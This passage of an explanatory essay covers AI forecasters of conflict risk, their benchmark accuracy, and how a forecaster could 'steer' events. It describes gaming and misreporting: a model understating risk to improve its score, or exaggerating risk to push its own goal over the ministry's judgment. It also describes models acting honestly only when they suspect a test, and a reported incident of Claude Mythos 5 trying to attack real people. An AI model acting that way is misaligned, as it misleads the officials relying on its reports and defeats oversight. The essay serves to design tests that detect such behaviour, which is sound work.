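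By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked first, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached parity.

There are two serious objections to this comparison. The first is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, compares this in *Not So Fast* to a race that the human runners left two years ago. The second objection concerns the market questions, where entrants receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that by 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price itself,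 and none had clearly beaten it.

FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the latest round, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Together with ForecastBench, these results are good evidence that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones on general questions.

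But a forecaster can also rank high on a leaderboard by gambling rather than through skill, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose the outcomes in ten districts all depend on one ceasefire, which has a 50% chance of holding. An honest forecaster says 50% for each district and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 100% for all ten scores either 0 or 1. If enough gamblers enter, one who guessed right will finish above the honest forecaster, and a ministry that hires the top scorer will hire a gambler.

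Live tests also give AI forecasters little opportunity to steer events. A typical FutureEval question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, criticizes such benchmarks for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Few people would change what they do because of a bot's answer to such questions. The same may be true of conflict questions for now, since Schvitz and colleagues describe a survey that found little use of AI tools among policymakers.

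### What language models know about obscure wars

ForecastBench generates some of its questions from ACLED's records of political violence. AI systems matched the superforecasters on computer-generated questions in May 2026, but that result combines questions about conflict with others about share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia data.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on conflict alone. The models had to predict whether a country's conflict deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries. Nemkova scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of escalations predicted with the share of warnings that came true.

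| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model using recent deaths | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| "Yes" every time | 0.333 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five that occurred there. Both models' predictions seem to have been based largely on a country's reputation.

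But the comparison was uneven, because the language models received only the country's name and the dates, while the statistical model had recent death counts. Nemkova then gave the language models the trend in violent events over the previous three months, and their overall scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. However, the question was about deaths, and event counts don't measure those. The results are a good reason not to ask a language model on its own about an obscure war, but they are weak evidence about current systems that search the news.

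*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) has a set-up closer to what an operator would use. It supplies 60 days of evidence for each of 310 cases in five countries, including conflict statistics and the scores of two statistical models. It defines escalation as deaths above 130% of a recent baseline, which would be misleading once people acted on the warnings. If mediators cut deaths from 100 to 50 in one fortnight, a rise to 70 in the next would count as an escalation, even though fewer people died than before the mediators came.

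### Small programs that learned to change their own test

Experiments on steering have used much simpler systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced "unit tests", tiny tasks in which a program can improve its score either as intended or by changing the data it will receive later.

In one test, the program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A program that exploits this accepts a worse score now for a better one later.

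In the other, the program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never learn to cooperate.

Programs trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed. The scoring had not changed, but selection kept the copies that happened to have improved their own future data.

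A different learning method, Q-learning, also failed the game in three of five runs without any selection among copies, so such selection isn't the only cause. The program usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated before, and it attributed that reward to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed readers' interests. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. If a weak conflict forecaster passes a steering test, that may therefore be poor evidence that a stronger successor would pass.

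Their remedy was to rotate the programs among several copies of the environment, so that when one program manipulates its copy, the next program to arrive benefits instead. This worked well in the unit tests but not on the simulated news site. It would not help the ministry either, because a forecaster that reports 55% instead of 60% gains on that same forecast, before anyone could move it to another region.

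Hudson's experiments are closer to the ministry's problem, because his small models influenced a decision and were scored on its outcome. After some of them had learned to steer, he tried to train it out of them. Cutting the link between the forecast and the decision during training, as if the models were learning from history, reduced the steering. Making two different predictions from the same model compete reduced it faster and further. Hudson also reports that training the models on historical data first made no major difference, so a forecaster trained that way may still learn to steer if its later training rewards steering.

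### Past outcomes and outcomes the model has changed

Whether training rewards a model for steering events depends on where the outcomes come from and how developers use them. Suppose developers train a model on past outcomes, recorded before the model existed, in districts of which 60% turned violent. The model's forecasts can't change those outcomes, so a forecast of 60% gets the best score and training pushes the model towards it.

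Suppose the developers train the model on outcomes from after the ministry began acting on the forecasts. If they refit it to those outcomes as if the forecasts had not affected them, it will learn a risk of 30% from the districts with teams. This retraining problem can ruin forecasts without rewarding the model for steering events. But if the developers reward the model according to the score each forecast earned, training will favour a forecast of 55% over one of 60%, even if nothing in the model represents the ministry or its teams.

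A forecaster can learn to steer from little data. With about 13 districts for each forecast, the difference in average score already reaches two standard errors. Learning the opposite lesson from unread warnings takes about 1,500 of them, so a developer who mixes the two kinds of data could easily teach steering by accident.

Training a model only on past outcomes removes the reward for steering but doesn't guarantee honesty. A model that aims to report the probability and one that aims to get the best score would make identical forecasts on historical data, so training can't distinguish them. Hudson lists this among the ways steering could arise. A model trained to forecast only past events may behave differently once it has information that it can influence events. Language models also go through a lot of other training, some of which rewards them for achieving goals.

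### Forecasts that have to add up

Some errors show up without waiting for any outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes consistency checks that do not depend on outcomes. For the ministry's districts, an evaluator can ask a model for the chance that a team will come, the risk with a team, the risk without one, and the overall risk. The answers should satisfy

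*P*(violence) = *P*(team) × *P*(violence | team) + *P*(no team) × *P*(violence | no team).

If the model gives a 50% chance of a team, a 30% risk with one and a 60% risk without one, its overall forecast should be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%. An overall forecast of 55% would contradict its other answers. The evaluator should ask each question to a separate copy of the model, because a single copy could calculate the overall forecast from its other answers.

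A contradiction may come from confusion rather than steering. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

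Passing the check also doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest. A forecaster could falsely claim that teams make no difference by reporting a 90% risk with a team, 90% without one and 90% overall, and those numbers would be consistent.

Consistent and accurate conditional forecasts can still mislead the ministry. Suppose half the districts have a risk of 80% without a team, but always get one, which halves the risk. The other half have a risk of 20% and never get a team. The correct conditional forecasts are then 40% if a team comes and 20% if it doesn't, which is consistent with the overall risk of 30%. A minister comparing the two forecasts might wrongly conclude that teams double the risk.

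One remedy Alexander describes is to condition on more facts, such as how tense a district was beforehand. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for an AI system. He says at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. A simpler option is to ask, "What would the risk be if a lottery sent a team here?" A lottery removes the link between how dangerous a district is and whether the ministry sends a team there.

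### Changing the reader, the response and the score

To test directly for steering, an evaluator would give a language model the same dossier on a district several times, changing only who will read the forecast, what they will do in response and how the evaluator will score it. Each time, the evaluator would ask the model for the risk if nobody acts on its forecast and the risk if the ministry sends a team.

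If the evaluator asked only for "the chance of violence", an honest model could give different readers different answers, because their responses change that chance. But the no-action risk is 60% and the risk with a team is 30%, whoever is reading.

A forecaster might also try to reduce violence instead of improving its score, by exaggerating the risk so that the ministry sends a team. The ministry wants less violence too, but with exaggerated forecasts it could no longer weigh the danger against the cost and could send its teams to the wrong places. The table shows the no-action risk that each kind of forecaster would report.

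| What the model learns about its reader and score | Honest | Steers for its score | Steers for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will read it; scored on the outcome | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ministry sends a team above 55%; scored on the outcome | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Ministry sends a team above 55%; no score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ministry sends a team above 65%; no score | 60% | 60% | Just over 65% |

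The incentive to understate risk grows with the danger. If the risk is 90% without a team and 45% with one, reporting 55% instead of 90% to keep the team home improves the expected Brier score from 0.45 to 0.21. The evaluator should therefore include some very dangerous districts, and should also check the forecasts of risk with a team, since a forecaster can prevent deployment by claiming that teams wouldn't reduce the risk.

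A drop from 60% to 55% in one version would prove little, because small changes in wording can move a language model's answers. The model might also anchor on the 55% figure. Every version could therefore mention the threshold, with the ministry only filing forecasts above it in some versions and sending teams in others. The evaluator would measure how far the forecast drops when the ministry will act, both with and without a score at stake, and compare the two drops. If wording makes each drop vary by about 10 points, detecting a real difference of five points takes about 63 dossiers, or about 250 forecasts with four versions of each. The test doesn't require withholding help from any district.

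The evaluator also needs to know that the test can catch a steering forecaster. They could train one copy of the model on simulated outcomes that depend on its forecasts, and another on outcomes that don't. If the first copy has learned to report 55% but the test fails to flag it, then another model's pass is only weak evidence that it isn't steering.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this on a language model. The closest experiments, by Krueger and colleagues and by Hudson, used tiny systems that could not read a description of a ministry.

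Simulated worlds might offer more realism. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what happens with and without an action. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also sets a forecasting benchmark in a simulated world. An evaluator could pass a model's warnings to a player who acts on them, then replay the game without the warnings. This would directly measure the no-action risk and any violence that steering caused, though a model that behaves well in a game might not do so when advising a real ministry.

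### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects the test might report 60% throughout and steer events only after deployment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

In its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

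The steering test could require many more dossiers if the model often identifies cases as possible tests. Suppose a forecaster normally understates the risk by five points but reports its actual estimate whenever it identifies a case as a possible test. If that happens in 43% of cases, the average understatement falls to just under three points, and the evaluator needs about 190 dossiers instead of 63. At 90%, it falls to half a point, and the evaluator needs about 6,300. These figures are only illustrative, since the 43% doesn't come from a forecasting test and the 90% is hypothetical.

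A forecaster that steers events should fail the test even if it suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to its assigned task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A forecaster that understates the risk in a test because it thinks the ministry is fictional might also mistake a real ministry for a fictional one.

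An operator can run the test on real warnings instead of relying on fiction. If the ministry already withholds some warnings at random to measure accuracy, it can draw lots before asking for each forecast and truthfully tell the model whether officials will see it. If the model reports risk honestly, its average forecast should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If forecasts vary by about 20 points between districts and the ministry withholds 5% of them, the evaluator would need about 130 withheld warnings to detect an average understatement of five points in the ones officials read. The test compares only forecasts, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

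The model might still detect from the lottery that someone is comparing the two groups, and so give honest forecasts in both. But the ministry acts on these forecasts, so it would get honest warnings for as long as the lottery continued.
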